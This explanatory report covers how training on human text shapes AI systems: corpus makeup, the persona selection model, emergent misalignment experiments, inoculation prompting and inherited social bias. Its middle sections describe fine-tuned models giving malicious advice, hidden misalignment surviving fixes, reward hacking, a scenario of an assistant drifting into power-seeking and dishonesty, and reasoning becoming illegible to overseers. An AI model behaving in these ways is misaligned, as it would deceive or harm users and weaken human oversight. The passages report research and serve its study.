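# How training on human data would shape an artificial general intelligence

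## What human data is an AI trained on, and why would an AGI start there?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, as are the agents that write software. The models get most of their abilities from their corpus, the data developers train them on. It consists of web pages, code, scientific papers and books, and in many systems pictures, sound and video as well. People made most of it for one another, without AI in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Developers will probably build one from the same material.

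People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's GPT-6 Astra model marked the start of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI was here. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, "When will AGI really have arrived?"). This is stricter than the definition above, which requires neither autonomy nor superiority. According to the same article, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. The ARC Prize team, which ran the test,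 still declined to call the model AGI.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it lumps together separate, purpose-built systems. This objection is weaker against claims about one specific technology, such as large models that learn by predicting human-made data.

### Inside a corpus

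*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that most developers disclose little more than a corpus's size, cut-off date and main sources. But the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks the main corpus down by source. The corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one.

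| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints with their formulas | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

The web pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived more than 300 billion pages over 15 years. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents. It filtered out spam, adult sites, badly formed text and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. A classifier, whose examples of good text included forum explanations and chatbot conversations, then scored each page for quality. The team discarded low-scoring pages and upsampled the best ones, repeating them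 up to seven times.

To set the balance of topics, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures and worked out which mixture would do best on a set of test questions. That mixture gave science, mathematics and software a far larger share than they have on the web. When the team optimized for coding or for general questions instead, it got a different mixture. A corpus therefore reflects what its builders wanted the model to be good at, and is far from a random sample of what people write.

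The table doesn't list books or forums separately, though its web pages must include plenty of forum text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a small research corpus of about 60 billion tokens, of which the forum site Reddit supplies 11.9% and books 8.1%. *MixtureVitae* (2025) draws on patents, company filings and transcripts of online video. The share of books in the leading commercial corpora is hard to know, and copyright disputes give companies a reason not to disclose it. Those corpora are probably much larger than Olmo 3's. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 25 trillion for Nvidia's small Nemotron 3 Nano. These totals can count the same text more than once.

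Olmo 3's corpus is English by design, and multilingual corpora also tend to be mostly English. English is the language of 49.5% of websites whose language is known, according to the August 2026 figures in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Its share of training text is often higher. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) report in *HPLT 3.0* that English makes up 78% of the tokens in FineWeb, a widely used open collection, and 55% of the 30 trillion tokens in their own collection, which they built to cover almost 200 languages. The multilingual portion of the Nemotron 3 Nano mixture is 5%, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

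Olmo 3 learns from text alone. Leading commercial systems also train on images, audio and video, often with captions or transcripts attached. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) cites an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model. In addition, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video.

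### What the record leaves out

Most of what people say and do never enters this training data, huge as it is. Speech is the clearest example. In *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), the psychologist Matthias Mehl explains that he and a colleague pooled 22 studies of about 2,200 people who wore recorders between 2005 and 2019, and found that they spoke an average of roughly 12,700 words a day. The participants were all American or European, so these samples cannot show whether people elsewhere talk as much. If the world's eight billion people do, they say something like 100 trillion words a day, well over the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen 3's whole training run. Almost all of this speech is lost, and what does reach a corpus is mostly language that somebody chose to publish.

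Much writing is out of reach too. The United States National Archives' *Record Group Explorer* estimates that the agency holds about 12.2 billion pages of text, a rough figure that archivists derive from shelf volume. By April 2026 the agency had scanned and posted 3.78% of those pages.

The online text in small languages is lopsided. In as many as 25 of the language sets that Oepen and colleagues assembled, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites, so a model trained on one of those sets would learn the language mainly from scripture. Some text is also mislabelled. Fluent speakers who checked the Bosnian set found that it consisted mostly of Serbian.

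Text and video also leave out some of what practical skill requires. A written recipe doesn't include how hard to press the dough, and a video shows the hands but not the forces. Goldberg argues that robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, which the internet does not contain. When Goldberg wrote, the largest reported set of such data held about one year of recording, compared with the 100,000 years of text and images.

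Companies are now paying to fill this gap. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours (about 1,100 years) of first-person video within two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part, according to 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For ten yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots"). The article also reports that Nvidia used more than 400,000 hours of such video to train a robot model, GR00T 2, and that the model's average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, though the cameras do not record force or touch. The workers who wear the cameras do not always know what the video is for. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory, learned the purpose of her head-mounted camera from a reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). AI labs buy this kind of data too. One startup that pays gig workers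 to film physical tasks told Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, that its customers include three frontier labs.

### From prediction to assistant

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of one exercise repeated trillions of times. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that the human author actually wrote and computes a penalty, the prediction loss:

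$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A training text might contain the words "She opened the door with her". If the next word is "key", and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the next word is "elbow", and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens people wrote become slightly more probable.

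Over a whole corpus, a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "key" follows those words 70% of the time and "elbow" 30%, a model that predicts exactly 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 0.99 to "key" and 0.01 to "elbow" averages 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever "elbow" appears. The formula doesn't measure truth, so where people usually write something false, a model lowers its loss by predicting the false continuation.

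Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in the style of almost any writer or character but does not consistently answer questions. Several more training stages follow, and Olmo 3 shows them in order.

Midtraining continues the same prediction exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The Olmo team labels more than half of this text synthetic, meaning that AI wrote it, often by reworking human text. For one part, an OpenAI model turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. A short extra stage then trains Olmo 3 to handle longer inputs, using 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the size of the model.

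Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. The Olmo team first trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, which is still prediction but on a narrower set of text. Next, the team shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it toward whatever earns reward. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as people would.

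Training the base model took over 90% of the computing used for Olmo 3. For the larger version, with 32 billion weights, it took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the finished reasoning model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining typically accounts for most of the computing and data used in modern language models. Pretraining may take a smaller share of computing at the leading companies if they use reinforcement learning heavily.

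### Why an AGI would probably start here

The main reason to expect an AGI to start with human data is that every leading system has done so, and the companies best placed to build an AGI have invested their money and experience in this approach. There is also a technical reason, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces occasionally. A network with random weights, set to prove a theorem, outputs gibberish, so it never earns a reward and never improves. A base model gets some of its first attempts right. Even the Olmo team's RL-Zero variant, which skips the imitation of good answers and the comparison of pairs, starts from the Olmo 3 base model, which was trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text.

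An AGI might not follow this precedent, though. Programs for chess and Go have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, without learning from any human games. This worked because the rules allowed unlimited practice and gave every game a clear result. If someone built a training environment with the same advantages for intellectual work in general, human text might become optional. So far, no one has built a leading system that way.

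Models that start on synthetic data can still rely mostly on ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies models that train on synthetic data first, but web pages make up at least 76.9% of each mixture in the comparison. Robots could also supply training data. Goldberg describes machines that sort parcels or drive taxis and record their own work, which gives developers data that no person wrote or filmed. Those recordings help with physical skill, but it is less clear how they would replace the knowledge in written text.

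Developers seem more likely to reduce their reliance on human data gradually than to abandon it all at once. They already mix in a lot of AI-written material, and the supply of human text is limited, so human text may make up a much smaller share of future training data than it does today. But the models that write this material were first trained on human data, so an AGI trained largely on their output would still learn from human data indirectly.

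### Knowledge, conduct and discovery

Data could shape a future system in ways that are easy to confuse. The best-measured effect is on a system's knowledge and skills. When the Olmo team gave a partly trained model a short extra training run that included mathematical web pages rewritten by AI, its score on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 18.5 points.

A model can know in detail how fraud works and never commit it, just as a detective can. Much of post-training aims to change how a model acts rather than what it knows. To find out whether habits from the corpus survive post-training, researchers have to test the model's behavior directly rather than rely on mathematics scores.

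Knowing what went into a corpus is not enough to tell the limits of what a system trained on it could discover. A model might work out a theorem that was missing from its training data without help, while one trained on every published proof might add nothing new.

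## How does learning to predict human writing turn into behaviour?

A base model only continues text, while the assistant built on it answers questions, refuses some requests and writes software. The best-developed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, meaning the real and fictional characters in its corpus, and post-training then favours one of them, a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, sets out this explanation and gives it its name.

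Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea as their own. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus each described language models as simulators of the people behind a text. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues compared chatbots to actors playing a role, and in 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist wrote about the assistant as a character.

### Why predicting text means modelling people

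In a hypothetical forum, half the members are polite and half are rude. Polite members begin their replies with "Thanks" 80% of the time, and rude members 10% of the time. A model that ignores who is writing does best by giving "Thanks" a probability of 0.45 every time, and its average loss on that first word is 0.69. A model that infers each member's manner from earlier posts can use 0.8 for polite members and 0.1 for rude ones, which cuts the average loss to 0.41. Pretraining therefore strengthens whatever circuitry tells the two groups apart.

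Predicting stories and speeches also requires some model of people. In a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed for Marks and colleagues, Linda hopes that a former colleague, David, will recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. David gives a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what Linda doesn't know, what David wants and what kind of story the author is telling. Predicting a speech by Barack Obama similarly requires some model of his opinions and style. But a model of a person can be shallow. Swear words alone are enough to identify many rude forum members.

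A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. If a developer gives it a transcript in which an AI helps a user, it will most likely continue the transcript with more help. In 2021 researchers did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training builds this behaviour into the model's weights and makes the assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless.

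Marks and colleagues distinguish the network that generates the text from the assistant, a character in that text. They think it is reasonable to ask what the assistant believes or wants, as readers do with a character in a novel, even if the network has no beliefs or wants. They also accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as using Anthropic's format for operating software tools, and that the character can vary between conversations.

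### Training examples as evidence about a character

In the persona selection model, pretraining leaves a network with a range of expectations about the assistant, who might turn out to be kind, rude or manipulative. These expectations are the pretraining prior. Each post-training example then works as evidence. Characters who would probably have given that answer become more probable, and the others become less so. Bayes' rule describes the update for a character *c*, a request *x* and an answer *y*:

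$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Suppose the assistant could be one of only two characters, a careful engineer with a prior probability of 0.95 or a saboteur with 0.05. When a user asks for ordinary code, the engineer writes something insecure with probability 0.01 and the saboteur with probability 0.5. (Again, the numbers are illustrative.) After one training example that contains insecure code, the probability of the saboteur is

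$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.025}{0.0345} \approx 0.72$$

A second example would raise the saboteur's probability to 99%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, and both characters were equally likely to comply, with probability 0.9, the saboteur's probability would stay at 5%. A model can therefore learn very different things from the same code, depending on the request that comes before it.

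A third possible character writes insecure code but behaves well in everything else. This character predicts the training examples exactly as well as an all-round saboteur does, so which one the model learns depends on the prior. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, makes this argument in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A person who is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would be very strange, and the pretraining data contain hardly anyone like that. Evans adds that this explanation is incomplete, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

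### Emergent misalignment and inoculation

In 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a chosen dataset. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this broad misalignment largely disappeared when the team fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The Bayesian example predicts this pattern.

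In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that the training drew on something already present in the model. One of their models referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

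To see how fine-tuning on bad answers had changed GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into patterns called features. The fine-tuning had increased the activity of a feature that responds most strongly, in ordinary web text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar test on a small set of internal directions that exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

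These results suggest that a villainous persona was already in the model, but they don't show that training on stories about villains is enough to bring it out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that activate such features most strongly, and found many stories of villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The persona selection model offers an explanation, since an assistant's bad answers are evidence about the assistant itself and not just about a character in a story. However, the AI-written texts were also phrased differently, which might explain the result instead.

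Fine-tuning is at most loosely Bayesian. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers per subject, and the models then gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of open-ended test questions. A strict Bayesian update on that many examples would put almost all the probability on the assistant being bad, so either the actual update is much weaker or a bad assistant often answers normally. Marks and colleagues also think that equating fine-tuning with conditioning on evidence is somewhat too strong.

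Developers can use the same logic to stop a model from learning unwanted habits. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed it for testing. This model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put little pressure on the model to make Spanish a general habit.

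The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code, the model still learned to write such code but showed far less general malice. An instruction describing the model as writing code with subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors did not. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes training a model to give answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as with ordinary training, but hardly any briefer.

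The misalignment can remain hidden, though. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" still brought out broad misalignment in their inoculated models, and they could not fully explain why. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises related work by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried inoculation, diluting the bad data with good data, and further training on harmless data. All three made models look well behaved on general tests but left them misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data.

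This weakens an encouraging result from Wang and colleagues, who had needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment their tests could detect. Evans describes a clear case of the problem to Qureshi, in which his team fine-tuned a model on normal recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model learned to act as a different assistant in conversations about the sea. When a user asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

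### Learning a character from scattered facts

Traits other than malice spread too. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as though it were the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. In another experiment that Evans describes, the training data consisted of 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, each harmless alone, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. The team had kept politics out of the data, so those views could only have come from earlier training. A filter that checks training examples one at a time would have passed all 90.

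A model can also learn a behaviour from descriptions alone. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of them, including statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. The data included no German answers from Pangolin. When later prompted in English to give Pangolin's reply to a question, the model sometimes answered in German. This is out-of-context generalisation, in which the model acts on information from its training that is not in the prompt.

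After fine-tuning, GPT-3 behaved as described 17% of the time across the seven chatbots, up from about 2%. The team had to include 300 different paraphrases of each description. With 300 identical copies, the score was at most 6%, which the team attributed to noise. When the prompt identified a chatbot only indirectly, for example by the company that made it, the best model scored 9%. These are low scores from old models, but larger models did better than smaller ones. Real corpora also repeat important facts in many wordings and contain a great deal about AI systems, so other researchers have tested whether writings about AI change how models behave.

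### Human traces in the assistant

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as if they were human, which is what we would expect if they draw on human characters. When a user asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claims to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. "Our ancestors" could be a stock phrase from articles about diet, but the blazer is harder to explain that way, because the model had to invent a body and clothes for the assistant.

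Evidence from inside the networks is stronger, because researchers can change a feature and observe the effect. Marks and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. Other features respond to people being secretive or sarcastic in pretraining text, and amplifying these features makes the assistant secretive or sarcastic too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion as accurately as their post-trained versions, so post-training did not create that ability.

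Researchers have also found a direction in several models' internal activity that corresponds to how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models these were trained from, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to trick them out of character.

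Post-training creates some new features, though under 1% of the total in one study that Marks and colleagues cite. They warn that features carried over from pretraining may also be easier for researchers to interpret and that, if so, the published evidence makes the assistant look more human than it is.

### Can the account make predictions?

Critics object that the persona selection model explains results too easily after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not saboteurs, so if Betley's models had merely become careless, supporters could have counted that as a success for the theory too.

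Adding a careless engineer to the earlier example helps to judge this objection. Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.80 for the careful engineer, 0.15 for the careless one and 0.05 for the saboteur, and the careless engineer writes insecure code with probability 0.3. After one insecure example, the careless engineer is the most probable character at 58%, as the critics would expect, but the saboteur's probability still rises from 5% to 32%. The account therefore predicts an increase in malicious answers, not that every answer will be malicious, and the experiments found such an increase. The flaws in the training examples also looked more deliberate than ordinary mistakes, because the model had to fill in only a few missing lines of a program and the flaws appeared in those lines for no apparent reason.

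If post-training selects a character that pretraining has already taught, the base model should recognise that character's writing. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested this prediction with Olmo 3. Amram gave the post-trained version a hidden instruction to secretly want to harm the user while acting helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed every answer that revealed anything suspicious.

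Next, Amram had the base model calculate the probability of each remaining answer *x* after two different introductions. One introduction (*A*) described an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and the other (*B*) an ordinary assistant. The score for an answer is the difference

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid A) - \log P(x \mid B)$$

Amram added up the scores of 30 answers at a time. Sets from the secretly harmful assistant scored higher than sets from the ordinary one in 94% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram asked the post-trained model directly which assistant had written the answers, the equivalent figure was 36%, and 48% for GPT-4.1. The base model evidently associated slight differences in wording with the hidden intention. The test used small models, and the intention came from an instruction rather than training. When the assistants produced lists of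 numbers instead of advice, the method could still tell one that loved owls from one that loved trains, but not a secretly harmful one from a secretly friendly one.

Other findings fit the account less well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models chose different goals to practise than people did, and that telling them to act as human participants made little difference. A model with a good repertoire of human characters should have chosen more like a person when given that instruction.

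Assistants also make mistakes that few people would make. Some have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then told the user that this was incorrect. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to a network that portrays its character badly, as a novelist who knows little physics might have a scientist say that water boils at 50°C. They may be right, but almost any strange behaviour could be explained this way, which makes their account harder to refute.

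### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the network has aims of its own. If it does, giving the assistant a good character solves only part of the problem. A popular image of this possibility is the shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the network plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop at any time. The opposing view is that the network is like an operating system, which runs the assistant as a program and has no goals of its own.

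There are also possibilities in between, in which a mechanism that Marks and colleagues call a router chooses between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray someone who lies about them, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user would be misled although no character had lied. Even a simple router could pursue a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged.

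Some evidence counts against a hidden agent. When a request for a poem about cats reaches Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual chat formatting, the model may treat the request as a line in a computer file and continue the file, as a base model would. Marks and colleagues usually see no coherent goals in such text.

In a different experiment, however, researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually assigned probabilities near 50%.

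The model was continuing the user's words here, so the assistant's preferences had somehow spread beyond the assistant's own lines. A post-trained model therefore can't be purely a predictor of human text. This doesn't show that there is a shoggoth, because post-training might have spread the assistant's traits to everything the model writes. Evans currently guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in today's models comes from personas. He thinks reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, may be an exception.

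### Would heavy reinforcement learning make an AGI less human-like?

An AGI may undergo far more reinforcement learning than the models in most of these experiments. Reinforcement learning can produce a system that pursues a goal without a human character to draw on, as it did with self-taught Go programs. Marks and colleagues think this is more likely in work with no human equivalent, such as running hundreds of factories at once from sensor readings.

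Marks and colleagues also give reasons why the human character might last. Adapting a character that the network already has is easier than building a new decision-maker, just as evolution made wings and flippers out of existing forelimbs. Newer training corpora also describe earlier AI assistants, which gives later systems a character to copy. Companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their account had not become a worse guide to how assistants behave.

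Prior knowledge can also steer reinforcement learning. Berglund and colleagues trained a small model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a modest reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for writing in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model that had read the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while a model that had not read them never discovered the larger reward.

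*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how training gradually distorts the assistant. Training first gives the system a helpful, harmless and honest identity. Long training on difficult tasks then changes what that identity means, so that a convenient falsehood no longer counts as dishonest and completing the task outweighs telling the truth. Gathering resources and impressing people begin as means to an end and become goals in themselves. More intensive training eventually makes the original identity unrecognisable, and the assistant resembles nobody in the corpus because it has changed, not because it was hiding an alien mind. The scenario is a forecast, but each step is a specific change that researchers could look for.

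The language of models' reasoning is already changing. When a model learns by imitating written examples, every departure from them raises its loss, but reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer puts no such pressure on the reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly use odd vocabulary and ungrammatical constructions, and that some passages are illegible to people. Strange wording doesn't prove that a model has strange aims, but it removes one of the easier ways to check its aims, which is to read its reasoning.

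Power-seeking or cheating on tests would not show whether a system had stopped acting as human characters, because ambitious and dishonest people do the same things. Applying Amram's method repeatedly during reinforcement learning might be more informative. If the base model gradually became worse at recognising the assistant's intentions, the assistant would probably be becoming less like the characters in the corpus, although a change in wording alone could have the same effect. Researchers could also build a detector from a model's internal activity when it plays characters who lie, and try it on a model that misleads users. If the detector found nothing, the deception might come from a router and not from a dishonest assistant. Reward-seeking that continued whichever character the model was playing would be more direct evidence of an aim outside the characters.

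A human-like character might not be enough to make a much more capable system safe. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a persona would not develop into a superintelligence in the way a person would, so it would not arrive at the values a person would. No experiment on present models can settle this, because the claim is about systems that don't exist yet. But the essay identifies an assumption that the persona selection model leaves open, that a character learned from human writing would keep its values as its abilities grew far beyond those of anyone in the corpus.

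## Which human biases does a model take over from text?

A model that learns to imitate people from their writing also picks up what the writers assumed about one another. Bias here means a systematic tilt in how a model treats groups of people or points of view, whether or not anyone intended it. Training text can bias a model in three ways. It may contain far more writing by some people than by others. Its writers may have been prejudiced. Or they may have accurately described an unequal world, in which case the model learns the inequality along with the facts.

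### Three routes from text to bias

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove it disproportionately. A model trained on such data gets little practice predicting how speakers of the dialect write, and learns about them mostly from other people's texts.

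A model can pick up prejudice from word statistics even if no sentence in its training text is openly hostile. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues studied word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes from which words appear near each other in web text. The vectors for European American names were closer to those for pleasant words than the vectors for African American names were. This matched results from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair such words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) explains the mechanism with a harmless example. The word "cause" is neutral, but people mostly write about the causes of damage and illness, so both people and programs learn to associate it with bad things.

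Researchers need independent data about the world to tell whether a model's associations are prejudiced or accurately reflect real inequality. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. Nine language models trained on internet text nevertheless associated women with youth, as do online images. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with age (a correlation of 0.87). The researchers also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to Nature Asia (2025), and when it graded the résumés, it rated older men highest.

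Most nurses are women, so a model that learns to associate women with nursing is right about nurses in general. It can still be unfair to a man who applies for a nursing job.

### How copying becomes exaggeration

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, so a well-trained base model should reproduce a tilt at about its original size. The tilt can grow afterwards, when a program chooses words from the model's probabilities. Most systems have a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes each probability *p* before the choice:

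$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a corpus refers to nurses as "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities. At a temperature of *T* = 1, its stories contain the same proportions. At *T* = 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities, giving 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 94% and 6%. If the program always takes the most likely word, every nurse in its stories is "she". Developers often lower the temperature to make answers more consistent, but this can remove a minority in the corpus from the output.

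Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of options so that other software can act on the top one. In one test, the models had to choose who had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash model showed a mild preference for "girl" over "boy", giving it an average probability of 0.59 against "boy". But "girl" was its top answer in 89% of the cases where it picked one of the two.

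The makers of these models recommend acting only on confident answers. Havinga tested this on questions that describe two people and give no evidence about which of them fits a stereotype. A confidence threshold removed many unjustified answers, but stereotyped answers were more likely to remain. In IBM's granite-switch model, their share of the unjustified answers rose from 76% to 85%.

The form of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models penalised African American English more when they compared two tweets than when they rated each separately. Recruiters and search engines often compare candidates, so tests in which a model rates one text at a time may understate its bias in practice.

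### Names, dialects and job applications

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models made positive statements about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers harshly when only their dialect hinted at their race. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a much larger test on 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short biographies that differed only in the person's first name. In the other, they judged 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English.

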